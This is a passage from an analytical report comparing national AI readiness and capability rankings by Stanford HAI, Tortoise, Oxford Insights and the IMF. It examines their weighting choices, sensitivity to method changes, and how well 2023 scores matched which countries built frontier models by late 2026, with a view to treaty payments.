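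Iida and colleagues also include a note in which the firm's chief executive predicts a clearer split in 2026 between "model makers", the few nations able to build cutting-edge AI, and "model takers", which manage its effects. None of the six pillars shows which group a country is in. Egypt and Serbia both score 100 for policy capacity, ahead of the United States and China at 92.5.

### Why China came eighth

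The first version of the 2025 ranking, from December 2025, put China sixth with 75.55 points, ahead of Singapore and South Korea, as Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*. Oxford Insights replaced that version in January 2026 because it had incorrect scores and rankings. China is now eighth, and the table shows the countries above it. The totals for the Netherlands and the countries below it come from applying the weights above to the published pillar scores.

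| Country | Policy capacity (10%) | AI infrastructure (25%) | Governance (15%) | Public sector adoption (15%) | Development and diffusion (25%) | Resilience (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 92.5 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 | 88.36 |
| France | 77.5 | 76.3 | 90.0 | 97.2 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 80.81 |
| United Kingdom | 100 | 72.5 | 92.3 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 83.3 | 77.75 |
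| Netherlands | 92.0 | 69.9 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 77.18 |
| South Korea | 96.0 | 68.2 | 90.7 | 79.2 | 65.9 | 82.7 | 76.89 |
| Germany | 84.5 | 73.3 | 91.2 | 82.9 | 66.2 | 73.4 | 76.78 |
| Singapore | 85.0 | 74.5 | 78.3 | 92.5 | 64.2 | 76.4 | 76.41 |
| China | 92.5 | 78.4 | 91.1 | 49.0 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 76.27 |

China's position is due to its score on one pillar, public sector adoption, where it gets 49.0 against a world average of 54 and 82.8 for Bangladesh. If it had matched Germany's score on that pillar, its total would have been about 81.3, second only to the United States. China ranks second in the world on the two pillars closest to building models, "AI infrastructure" and "development and diffusion".

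Iida and colleagues say that their ranking of China probably understates its capabilities, because the government reveals little about its AI projects, outsiders have limited access to data on how China uses AI, and Chinese technology companies operate largely apart from Western platforms. As evidence, they cite the DeepSeek and Qwen models, state investment of more than $140 billion in chips, and research output in 2024 equal to that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. They judge that China's gap with the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranking suggests, so the publisher recommends its own judgement over its score for one of the two states that matter most to any agreement.

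If anything, the new weights helped China, which would have ranked 12th instead of 8th on an equal-weight average of the same six pillars. China was 23rd in the 2024 edition, and Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of its strength. But they also changed the question, the indicators and the weights that year, so the 15-place rise can't be attributed to China's progress alone. Spain rose from 31st to 13th between the same two editions.

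The correction is a separate problem for anyone who wants to write a score into a contract, because a payment made in December 2025 would have used the wrong figures. China's total rose from 75.55 to about 76.27 between the two versions, but its rank fell by two places. The Philippines moved from 49th to 43rd, but the revised report still lists its rise as seven places, which matches its old rank. Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) also made minor corrections to *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* two weeks after first publishing it. Governments can look for errors themselves, since Oxford Insights lets anyone download the full 2025 dataset.

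### The case of Latin America

A government in Latin America could reasonably object to Oxford Insights' weights. Iida and colleagues rank Latin America and the Caribbean seventh of nine regions, with an average score of 35.20, and last for development and diffusion, just below Sub-Saharan Africa. Yet Brazil scores 94.8 for public sector adoption, more than the United States, and Peru scores 90.4. Public sector adoption has a weight of 15%, while development and diffusion has 25%. If the pillars had equal weights, Brazil's total would rise by 3.9 points and Peru's by 4.8, while the United States' would fall by 0.7.

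Campello and colleagues, who work at Brazilian universities, make a more general version of this complaint. They point out that fixed weights are open to dispute, especially by nations that feel disadvantaged. They propose instead ranking countries by how often each one outscores the others when the weights vary at random.

Another response is to build a regional index, such as the one for Latin America in Puerta Pereira's survey. If such an index uses min-max normalisation, the region's best performer on each indicator sets the top of that scale. A ministry can then compare its country with neighbours that have similar budgets, but it learns little about how far the country is from the United States or China.

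These objections apply more to a measure of readiness than to an estimate of a country's chance of reaching the frontier. Good digital public services do not produce frontier models, and a low score for development and diffusion may accurately reflect a poor chance. But national scores do leave out joint projects. Chile leads Latam-GPT, an open language model that uses data from across the region. European governments share supercomputers through a joint undertaking, and the largest of them, JUPITER, is in Germany. None of the published scores includes a rule for dividing credit among countries that reach the frontier together.

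### The IMF's index of readiness to adopt

The IMF's economists built their index to study how AI will affect jobs and incomes. It is meant to show which economies are prepared to adopt AI, and the wealthier ones generally are. The IMF's *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (2024) estimates that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies, 24% in emerging economies and 18% in low-income countries. About 30% of jobs in advanced economies could benefit from it.

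The method is simple. As set out in the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a note on method, the economists rescale each indicator from 0 to 1 by min-max normalisation and average the results within four pillars:

- digital infrastructure
- human capital and labour market policies
- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics

The overall score is the simple average of the four. The economists also tried principal component analysis, which derives weights from how indicators vary together, and report equivalent results.

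Each pillar makes up a quarter of the score, but the number of indicators per pillar ranges from two to eleven. These are the effective weights if each line of the IMF's list counts as one indicator.

| Indicator | Pillar | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| How well the law adapts to digital business models | Regulation and ethics | 12.5% |
| Government effectiveness, and voice and accountability | Regulation and ethics | 12.5% |
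| Research and development spending as a share of the economy | Innovation and economic integration | 4.2% |
| Frontier technology readiness | Innovation and economic integration | 4.2% |
| Average tariff rate | Innovation and economic integration | 4.2% |
| Fixed telephone lines per 100 people | Digital infrastructure | 2.5% |
| Science and engineering graduates | Human capital and labour market policies | 2.3% |

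A survey answer about the legal system therefore counts three times as much as a country's research spending, and telephone lines count for slightly more than science and engineering graduates. "Frontier technology readiness" measures scientific publications and patents. No indicator covers AI chips, data centres or models.

The IMF index includes ten indicators that the IMF classes as perception surveys, such as how well pay reflects productivity. They make up about 45% of the score. Partly for this reason, the IMF advises against using the index to rank countries. It also says the index measures preparedness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it. It describes the data as available on request, so a government would have to ask for them before recalculating its score.

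News outlets rank the countries anyway. NDTV's list has Singapore at 0.80, Denmark at 0.78, the United States at 0.77 and China in 31st place at 0.63. China's rank is unsurprising because most of the indicators are rates per person or percentages, which give little credit for the size of its research effort or industry. The index also lowers a country's score for restricting the movement of capital and for weak public accountability.

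World Bank economists also use the index to measure readiness to adopt AI. They compare each country's score with what its economic structure would predict, looking for countries that do better than expected. A similar comparison could help a donor see where support for adoption would go furthest. It has little bearing on a state's odds of reaching the frontier, but preparedness may affect the other half of the price formula. A state that can make good use of foreign models may lose less by giving up its own, if it keeps access to them.

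### The four indices side by side

The last column of the table gives a generous estimate of how much of each index's score could relate to building frontier models. For the first three indices, it adds up every pillar or sub-pillar that concerns research, skilled people, capital, computing infrastructure or AI development. The IMF's pillars are more mixed, so its figure adds up the individual indicators for research spending, frontier technology readiness, science and engineering graduates, and credit to private businesses.

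| Index | Question | What it scores | Weighting rule | Share that could bear on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (2024 method) | How much AI activity, development and impact does a country have? | 36 countries, mostly by national totals | Median of the weights chosen by four team members | 69% at most |
| Tortoise (2023 weights) | How able is a country to produce and sustain AI? | 62 countries (83 in 2024), by totals and rates | Judgement after consultation, with less weight for incomplete data | 90% at most |
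| Oxford Insights (2025) | How well can a government harness AI for public benefit? | 195 countries, by the policies and resources of each | Six pillars at 10%, 15% or 25% | 50% at most |
| IMF (2023 data) | How prepared is an economy to adopt AI? | 174 economies, mostly by rates | Equal weights for the four pillars, and for the indicators within each | 15% at most |

China's rank falls as the values in the last column fall. It ranks second in the Stanford and Tortoise indices, eighth in Oxford Insights' and 31st in the IMF's.

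These percentages are upper limits, and the true shares are much lower. Tortoise's 90% includes all private investment in AI companies, most of which do not train large models. It also includes a count of data scientists based on sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, where a supermarket's sales forecaster may look much like someone who trains language models. Models and supercomputers, the indicators closest to frontier development, made up only 17% of Stanford's 2023 scores.

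France came 13th in Stanford's latest ranking and second in Oxford Insights' corrected one. A French negotiator could cite either, since both publishers are respectable and each ranking correctly answers the question its publisher asked. The choice would not change how close French companies and laboratories are to the frontier.

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is missing from both the IMF and Stanford indices. The IMF withdrew Taiwan's score in December 2024 because it had data for fewer than a quarter of the indicators in the digital infrastructure pillar. Oxford Insights ranks Taiwan 31st, between Belgium and Czechia.

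## How far rankings move when the method changes

Publishers revise their weights, indicators and data between editions, so a country's rank can change even if the country itself has not. If payments were tied to scores, each revision would cause someone to gain or lose money. The size of the problem depends on how much a ranking changes under other reasonable choices of method.

Campello and colleagues tested how far rankings in Tortoise's 2023 index move when the method changes. They kept Tortoise's data and its scores for 62 countries on the seven sub-pillars, and changed only how those seven scores are combined into one. The test is narrow, but it isolates the effect of the step that governments are most likely to argue about.

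### Sub-pillars that overlap

They began by checking whether the sub-pillars measure separate things. A correlation coefficient is 1 when two measures rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when there is no linear relationship between them. Four pairs of sub-pillars came out above 0.7:

| Pair of sub-pillars | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Research and commercial ventures | 0.86 |
| Research and development | 0.85 |
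| Development and commercial ventures | 0.83 |
| Research and talent | 0.76 |

These four sub-pillars make up 79% of a country's score. Government strategy, by contrast, has a correlation of only 0.23 with commercial ventures. Campello and colleagues conclude that the index counts much of the same information several times, and that research, which overlaps most with the rest, should count for less, although Tortoise gave it the largest weight.

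The coefficients may overstate the overlap because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else on most of these measures. Two extreme cases can produce a high correlation among 62 countries even if the correlation among the other 60 is weaker.

To correct for the overlap, Campello and colleagues replaced the weighted average with the Choquet integral, a formula that allows pairs of criteria to interact. Its general form is complicated, but when every pair overlaps, as here, it reduces to

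score = weighted average + ½ × sum over all pairs of (overlap × gap between the two scores)

The researchers estimate the overlap, a number between 0 and 1, from the correlations. The formula gives a country extra credit for the better of two overlapping scores. For example, if two criteria have equal weights and an overlap of 0.2, a country that scores 90 and 10 gets 50 from the average and 8 from the gap, for a total of 58. That puts it ahead of a country that scores 50 on both. The geometric average, described earlier, gave those two countries 30 and 50.

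This correction probably moves scores in the wrong direction for judging a state's odds of reaching the frontier. Research and investment are correlated across countries, but that does not mean one can replace the other. A developer needs both, and a formula that rewards lopsided countries treats a surplus of money as partly making up for a lack of researchers.

The correction is also very small in the version that Campello and colleagues prefer, which sets each overlap in proportion to the correlation. The largest overlap, between research and commercial ventures, is 0.0286, about a thirtieth of the correlation between them. The overlaps are this small because no sub-pillar may end up with a negative contribution of its own. Government strategy has a weight of only 4%, and its overlaps with the other six sub-pillars use up almost exactly that 4%, which caps the discount for every other pair.

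### Weights drawn at random

The larger part of the study drops Tortoise's weights altogether. The procedure, called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, has four steps.

1. Draw seven weights at random, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Score and rank all 62 countries with those weights.
3. Repeat this many times and record how often each country lands on each rank, which gives the probability that it holds that rank.
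4. Count how often each country outscores every other, and place one above another if it wins more than half the draws.

The fourth step produces a consensus ranking with a method adapted from Condorcet voting, treating each draw as one voter's ranking. Occasionally three countries form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a tie-breaking rule from voting theory then settles the order.

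Campello and colleagues ran the simulation twice, once with random weights that could take any values and once with random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, from research at the top to government strategy at the bottom. The table compares Tortoise's published ranks with the ranks from both runs and with those produced by keeping Tortoise's weights and applying the small correction for overlap.

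| Country | Published rank | Corrected for overlap | Any random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | 8 | Below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 9 | Below 10 | 6 |
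| Finland | 10 | 10 | 8 | Below 10 |

The United States and China stayed first and second in every version. South Korea came fourth with unrestricted weights and ninth with weights in Tortoise's order. Israel and Switzerland were outside the top ten in one simulation and just behind the United Kingdom in the other.

The United Kingdom falls from fourth to seventh only when the weights can take any values. Over many such draws, each sub-pillar's weight averages about 14%. That is about 12 percentage points less than Tortoise gives research and about 10 less than it gives commercial ventures, but more than the 4% it gives government strategy and the 6% it gives the operating environment. Anyone who accepts Tortoise's view that research matters most and strategy documents least therefore has no reason to lower the United Kingdom's rank.

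Unrestricted random weights can show that a rank does not depend on anyone's opinion about weights, as with the two leaders. Their main limit is that they cannot show that the published rank is wrong, because the method counts a draw that puts most of the weight on the operating environment equally with one that puts it on research. Hardly anyone would defend the first as a measure of AI capacity. Keeping Tortoise's order of weights removes the strangest draws but leaves the order itself untested.

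Campello and colleagues also argue that their consensus rankings are more robust than Tortoise's because they lie closer to the rankings from individual draws. That is partly because a consensus will normally be closer to the rankings it combines than an outside ranking is, much as an average is close to the numbers that went into it. This closeness does not make the consensus a better measure of AI capacity.

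### How many pairs change places

The study compares whole rankings using the Kendall distance, the share of country pairs whose order differs between two rankings. The distance is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when one is the reverse of the other. The 62 countries form 1,891 pairs, so multiplying a distance by 1,891 gives the number of reversed pairs.

| Compared with Tortoise's published ranking | Kendall distance | Pairs reversed |
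|---|---|---|
| Same weights, correction in proportion to the correlations | 0.21 | 402 |
| Same weights, older form of the correction | 0.29 | 542 |
| Random weights in Tortoise's order | 0.26 | About 490 |
| Any random weights | About 0.30 | About 570 |

On these figures, between a fifth and a third of all pairs of countries change order under methods at least as defensible as the original. Almost none of the reversals are near the top. The proportional correction leaves the same ten countries in the top ten and swaps two neighbouring pairs among them. The other 400 reversals must therefore all be among the 52 countries below, where they make up 30% of the 1,326 pairs.

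These distances may be too high, because the proportional correction adds at most a few points to a country's score. A country whose seven scores differ from one another by 20 points on average gains roughly 3.6 points, and one whose scores differ by 10 points gains about 1.8. That is enough to swap countries with neighbouring ranks, but reversing the order of three in ten pairs would take adjustments roughly as large as the differences between the countries' scores.

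The distance of 0.26 is even harder to explain. The restricted simulation keeps the order of Tortoise's weights, so it could have drawn those weights, and they are typical of its draws. Seven random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted and converted to shares, average roughly 25%, 21%, 18%, 14%, 11%, 7% and 4%, and Tortoise's weights are 26%, 24%, 15%, 14%, 11%, 6% and 4%. Campello and colleagues report that the individual draws are on average very close to the consensus, so Tortoise's ranking should be close too, yet they place that ranking about 490 pairs away from the consensus.

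Something other than the weights may therefore separate the published ranking from the recalculated ones, or the distance calculation may contain an error. The researchers have published their code, so anyone with the 2023 data could check. Until someone does, the distances are best treated as upper limits. The differences between the two simulations, such as South Korea's move from fourth to ninth, are more reliable evidence because the same procedure produced both rankings.

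### Why the middle moves and the top does not

Campello and colleagues found that moving one percentage point of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure makes Canada and South Korea swap places in Tortoise's index. Tortoise could not have justified either weight to the nearest percentage point, so it could not have justified the order of the two countries.

A little algebra shows when such a swap happens. Suppose country A is ahead of country B, and a builder moves some weight from one criterion to another. B overtakes A when

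weight moved × (B's lead on the criterion that gains + A's lead on the criterion that loses) > A's overall lead

If sub-pillar scores run from 0 to 100, the bracketed term cannot exceed 200, so Canada's lead over South Korea was at most 2 points and probably less than 1.

The same formula applies to Stanford's 2023 scores from the November 2024 release. With a bracket of 50 points, a substantial difference between two countries' strengths, moving 0.4% of the total weight would put France ahead of the United Arab Emirates, and moving 3.3% would put India ahead of the United Kingdom. China would need a shift of 60% to pass the United States. Fattorini and colleagues similarly warn that slight changes in weighting can significantly affect the ranks of countries in the middle and lower tiers, and that readers should interpret positions outside the top few with more flexibility.

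If a payment were tied to rank, for instance with a higher band for the top five, the change of 0.01 in two weights would have shifted the full difference between bands from Canada to South Korea. If it were proportional to the score, neither country's payment would have changed by more than the value of about one point. Scores are the safer choice, although they are also unstable in a way that rankings hide, as Stanford's revisions illustrate.

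### One year with several rankings

Stanford HAI published two versions of its Vibrancy Tool paper in 2024, one in September and one in November. Both rank the same 36 countries for 2023, using 42 indicators and eight pillars. The 2023 scores quoted so far come from the November version.

| Country | 2023 score and rank, September 2024 version | 2023 score and rank, November 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
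| United States | 70.78 (1st) | 70.06 (1st) |
| China | 36.41 (2nd) | 40.17 (2nd) |
| United Kingdom | 31.89 (3rd) | 27.21 (3rd) |
| United Arab Emirates | 28.96 (4th) | 22.72 (5th) |
| India | 28.16 (5th) | 25.54 (4th) |
| France | 27.88 (6th) | 22.54 (6th) |
| South Korea | 24.66 (7th) | 20.48 (7th) |
| Singapore | 23.28 (9th) | 18.15 (10th) |

Belgium ranked tenth in September but was out of the top ten by November, when Japan entered in ninth place. The order otherwise barely changed, but some scores changed considerably, even though both rankings covered the same year. The United Arab Emirates lost more than a fifth of its points, and China's score rose from 51% of the American score to 57%.

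A change in the weights probably explains part of this. The September version mentions only relevance as a basis for the weights. The November version adds data coverage, which Fattorini and colleagues give as the reason education and responsible AI have low weights. The United Kingdom, which had more AI degree courses than any other country, would lose points if education counted for less. Revised data could also have contributed.

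The November 2025 release seems to have changed the ranking for 2023 again. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) reports that India rose from seventh place for 2023 to third for 2024, and the United Kingdom from sixth to fifth. The evidence for the new 2023 ranks is thin. Fattorini and colleagues give no country ranks in their summary of the release. AI Spectrum India also reports that India rose from seventh to third, but dates those ranks to 2024 and 2025. Outlook Business still describes the tool as using 42 indicators, the number in the earlier method.

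If Outlook Business is right, India has been fifth, fourth and seventh for the same year. This can happen legitimately. The tool covers every year since 2017, and when the team changes the method, it can recalculate earlier years to keep the series comparable. Otherwise, a country's rank could jump in the year of the change even if nothing in the country had changed. New data can also alter past rankings, because correcting the top country's figure on an indicator changes every other country's normalised score. Fattorini and colleagues say that the team may also introduce new indicators during a year.

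Comparing ranks from different releases can change the size and even the direction of a country's movement. Under Stanford's 2025 method, India gained four places between 2023 and 2024, but it appears to gain only one if its 2023 rank is taken from the November 2024 release. The United Kingdom rose from sixth to fifth if both ranks come from the 2025 release, but fell from third to fifth if the 2023 rank comes from the earlier one.

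The earlier release also described the United Kingdom and India as a fairly stable middle tier, below the two leaders and above a group of countries that often changed places. According to press figures, that tier did not hold under the new method, which ranks three other countries between China and the United Kingdom in 2023.

An agreement that used such a score would therefore have to specify how to handle later revisions to an earlier year's figure. Keeping the original figure would make payments predictable but preserve any mistakes. Using the revised figure would mean recalculating old payments because a university team that is not a party to the agreement had changed the score.

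### The same countries in different indices

A country's rank varies more between publishers' indices than it does when a single index is reweighted. The table shows this for six mid-ranked countries.

| Country | Stanford, for 2023 (November 2024 release) | Tortoise, 2023 | Oxford Insights, 2025 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 4 | Below 10 | 27 |
| France | 6 | Below 10 | 2 |
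| South Korea | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Singapore | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The six countries make 15 pairs. Stanford and Oxford Insights order five of them differently. Stanford and Tortoise order nine or ten differently, depending on how Tortoise ranks India relative to France. Two random orderings would disagree on seven or eight pairs on average, so for these six countries, knowing Stanford's order doesn't help in guessing Tortoise's. This comparison understates the overall agreement between the two indices because it leaves out the leaders, on which they agree, and the many countries at the bottom. Agreement on the leaders is less useful to a negotiator, who would already know, for example, that the United States is ahead of Germany.

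The United Kingdom, South Korea and Germany have similar ranks in all three, but the ranks of Singapore, France and India vary. Singapore does well where a publisher adjusts for population and badly where totals dominate. India does the reverse because it has a large volume of research and software projects but less per person. The gap between the two is widest in the IMF's index, which is made up mostly of rates. In NDTV's list, Singapore comes first and India 72nd. France ranks second at Oxford Insights largely because of public sector adoption.

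Averaging the indices would not settle these differences. An average of AI activity, capacity and government readiness has no clear meaning, and its weights would depend on how many indices of each kind happened to be included. Better evidence can narrow disagreement about a single quantity, but it will not narrow the disagreement about Singapore's position, which depends on whether rankings should adjust for country size.

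Oxford Insights' ranking is also two years newer than the other two, and France and Singapore may have changed in the meantime. One would need the indices for the same year to separate real change from a difference in method.

### What a robustness test should include

The basic standard, set out in the OECD and European Commission handbook, is to recalculate the index by other methods and publish the range of ranks. According to Campello and colleagues, under the Commission's better regulation guidelines builders should also justify their weights with ethical, scientific or legal arguments and show how much the result depends on those weights. For AI indices, the test should also cover how builders fill gaps in the data, since some countries, such as Russia, have many.

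Changing one of these choices at a time shows which is responsible for a country's position. It helps to change them together as well, because two choices can reinforce each other and make the range of ranks wider than single changes show. For instance, dropping an indicator also changes the effective weight of the remaining indicators. Campello and colleagues varied only the weights of the seven sub-pillars and the averaging method. They assumed that Tortoise had done everything else properly, including weighting the indicators inside each sub-pillar.

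The publishers offer little by that standard. Fattorini and colleagues write that Stanford's tool follows best practice, including "thorough robustness checks", and refer readers to the methodology section. That section describes the checks on data sources and the choice of weights, but it gives no alternative rankings or ranges. Stanford HAI's sliders let users run part of the test themselves, but users see only one new ranking at a time and can't tell how typical it is.

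Tortoise's Alexandra Mousavizadeh mentioned tests of the weights in 2020, but Campello and colleagues fault the index for lacking a comprehensive sensitivity analysis.

The IMF advises against ranking countries at all, so it has less need to give a range of ranks. Its economists compared equal weights with statistically derived ones, but that comparison covers only part of the method because it leaves the indicators unchanged. Ten of those indicators are opinion surveys, each with its own error.

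Oxford Insights gives each country one score and one rank. Outsiders can calculate alternative rankings from the published data, such as the equal-weight average that put China 12th, but a proper test would try thousands of alternatives and print each country's range of ranks beside its name, such as "eighth, between third and fourteenth". A finance ministry would find it much harder to base a payment on that range than on a single rank.

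## Whether high scores have gone with frontier models

A ranking with unstable middle places could still help negotiators if the countries at the top went on to build the best models. Tortoise's 2023 index and Stanford's scores for 2023, taken here from the November 2024 release, are now old enough to check. Neither publisher offered them as forecasts, but treating them as forecasts shows how well a negotiator could have used a 2023 score to predict which countries would be near the frontier in late 2026. The test slightly favors Stanford, because some of the models in it already existed when Stanford published its scores.

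### What counts as reaching the frontier

The result depends heavily on how success is defined. Here, a country counts as successful if a developer based there released a general-purpose model between January 2024 and November 2026 that was no more than 12 months behind the best in the world. The gap is measured by Gan's calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the same level. A stricter version allows six months.

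The levels come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model. The index uses no national statistics. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.76 in March 2023, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

Even on a common scale, the measured lag depends on which dates are used. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145.28 in September 2025, compared with 146.76 for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and in April 2025 released the version that Epoch AI tested. Alibaba was therefore about five months behind o3's release and about nine months behind its announcement, so China meets the six-month rule only if the lag is measured from the release. The rule used here is based on release dates because outsiders cannot test a model that a company has only announced.

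The choice of test also affects which country appears to lead. Epoch AI found that American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that China's DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. If a treaty defined the frontier without naming the test, the two governments could argue about which of them was ahead.

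### Nine countries against the record

The table covers nine countries from the two top tens. It uses Stanford HAI's counts for 2025 of "notable models", which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being widely cited.

| Country | Stanford rank for 2023 | Tortoise rank, 2023 | Notable models, 2025 | Within 12 months of the best? | Within 6 months? |
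|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| China | 2 | 2 | 35 | Yes | At times |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 1 | Only through Google DeepMind | Only through Google DeepMind |
| India | 4 | Below 10 | Not listed | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | Below 10 | Not listed | No | No |
| France | 6 | Below 10 | 1 | Probably, in May 2025 | Too close to call |
| South Korea | 7 | 6 | 8 | No | No |
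| Singapore | 10 | 3 | 1 | No | No |
| Canada | Below 10 | 5 | 1 | No | No |

China's entry is the most certain after the American one. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The latest figure, from the late 2026 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*, is about six and a half months. That put China just outside the six-month rule, although it had been inside it before. A payment that depended on a six-month test could have started and stopped several times in three years without much change in what Chinese laboratories could do.

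France is hard to classify. Mistral Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scored 134.88, about the same as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.12), so Mistral was roughly half a year behind. But Epoch AI had limited data on the French model and gives a range of 124.93 to 136.49. The bottom of that range is below the score of the original GPT-4, which was then almost 26 months old. A developer still at Mistral Medium 3's level in December 2025 would have been about 14 months behind.

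The plain "no" entries rest on weaker evidence than a measured gap. Stanford HAI finds that model production remains concentrated in the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a study of national AI projects by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives Mistral and China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, as its examples of alternatives to American technology. Both sources could have missed a strong but little-tested model from Seoul or Abu Dhabi. The chart of notable models also covers only selected places, so the absence of India and the Emirates does not prove that they had none.

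On these entries, both top tens include the United States and China, and Stanford's also includes France. Leaving Google DeepMind aside, a 2023 forecast naming only the United States and China would have missed France, as Tortoise did, but would have avoided Stanford's seven wrong names and Tortoise's eight.

Countries below the two leaders can be compared more finely by their number of notable models. South Korea came third in the world in 2025 with eight, half of them from LG AI Research. Tortoise had ranked it behind Singapore, the United Kingdom and Canada, which had one each in 2025. Stanford had ranked it behind India, which led the world in citations of AI conference papers in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates, which Fattorini and colleagues credited with a significant number of notable and foundation models that year. A notable model can be far from the frontier, and one year's count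 is a small sample, but the 2025 count doesn't support either index's middle rankings.

Singapore is the largest mismatch between Tortoise's scores and frontier models. It is very good at AI for its size. Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world, according to Stanford HAI. In Singapore, 61% of people use generative AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States. Switzerland was also in Tortoise's top ten, but neither country has produced a model near the frontier.

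### Who gets the credit for Google DeepMind

The United Kingdom's result depends on one laboratory, Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014. Fattorini and colleagues mention DeepMind when they explain the country's third place.

Epoch AI lists the Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. If they count as British, Britain had the highest-scoring model in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 against 150.24 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier. Both indices would then have been right to rank Britain so high.

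Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's data but counts differently. It assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works at an institution based there. When it counts by organisation, it includes DeepMind under Google. Google released 14 notable models in 2025, and the United Kingdom was credited with one.

The price of British restraint should depend on what the British government could stop. It could restrict research in London, but unless the United States had signed too, it could not stop Google from continuing the work in California with its own chips and money. A British promise would be worth something, since some of the staff might not move, but less than the promise of a state that hosts the whole operation. If the United States and the United Kingdom both claimed a payment for Gemini, the other parties would be paying twice for the same models, so negotiators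 would need a rule for dividing the credit. Epoch AI's double listing shows how a country can pass a test for reaching the frontier without such a rule.

### DeepSeek and the investment indicator

DeepSeek did more than its recorded resources suggested. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which funded its work. Fattorini and colleagues take their investment figures from the data firm Quid and divide them into private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. Money that a parent company spends on its own subsidiary fits none of these categories, so their tool probably leaves it out. It probably also leaves out what Google and Alibaba spend on models from their own revenue.

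Counting High-Flyer's money would barely have raised China's score. The top of the 2023 scale was the American total of $67.22 billion, so $1 billion from High-Flyer would have added about 0.05 points. 80,000 Hours reports that DeepSeek said it trained its breakthrough model for $6 million, and compares this with tens of millions for American companies. The $6 million is DeepSeek's own claim and would have added 0.0003 points, but even a hundred times as much would have added only about 0.03.

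Yet DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.33 in January 2025, higher than Mistral's score four months later. Total national investment is a reasonably good indicator if each dollar produces about the same amount of progress, but it fails when one company with a few hundred million dollars and unusual staff gets further than a whole national industry. A country's chance of reaching the frontier depends on whether it has such a company.

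The company was not reflected in the 2023 scores. China ranked second anyway, so the omission did not lower its rank. A similar company in a country ranked 15th would not have changed that country's score, and the company's model would have been the first sign of the country's chance of reaching the frontier.

### Thirty-four countries without a success

Suppose first that only the United States and China have reached the frontier. That leaves 34 of the 36 countries in Stanford's ranking with no success in about three years. A statistician can turn a run of failures into an upper limit on the chance of success. If each country had the same chance p and the outcomes were independent, the probability that all 34 would fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 34 times. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

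(1 − p)³⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/34) = 8.4%

A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives 8.8%. Thirty-four straight failures would be surprising if the shared success rate were above those figures, but they are compatible with any lower rate, including zero.

The answer changes quickly if one or two countries change column.

| Successes among the 34 | Observed rate | 95% upper limit on a shared rate |
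|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.4% |
| France | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| France and the United Kingdom | 5.9% | 17.4% |

Counting France raises the limit by more than half, and France's place in the table rests on one model with a wide margin of error. If reaching the frontier were worth an illustrative $100 billion to a state, the price formula, p × V, would cap the payment to each of the 34 states, including Finland, at $8.4 billion without France and $13.2 billion with it.

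A negotiator would also need a single figure instead of a range, and the data alone do not provide a usable one. The observed rate is zero, which implies no payment. Bayesian statisticians avoid this by starting from a prior, an assumption about p made before seeing the evidence. After 34 failures, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives 2.8%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 1.4%. Both priors are standard, but the first implies a payment twice as large.

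The calculation assumes that the 34 countries' outcomes are independent, which is hard to defend because many of them depend on the same suppliers and the same foreign decisions. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. That rule lowered the odds of several countries at once. European countries also share supercomputers and regulations. If the 34 countries supply only as much information as ten independent ones would, the upper limit rises from 8.4% to 26%. If they supply only as much as five would, it rises to 45%.

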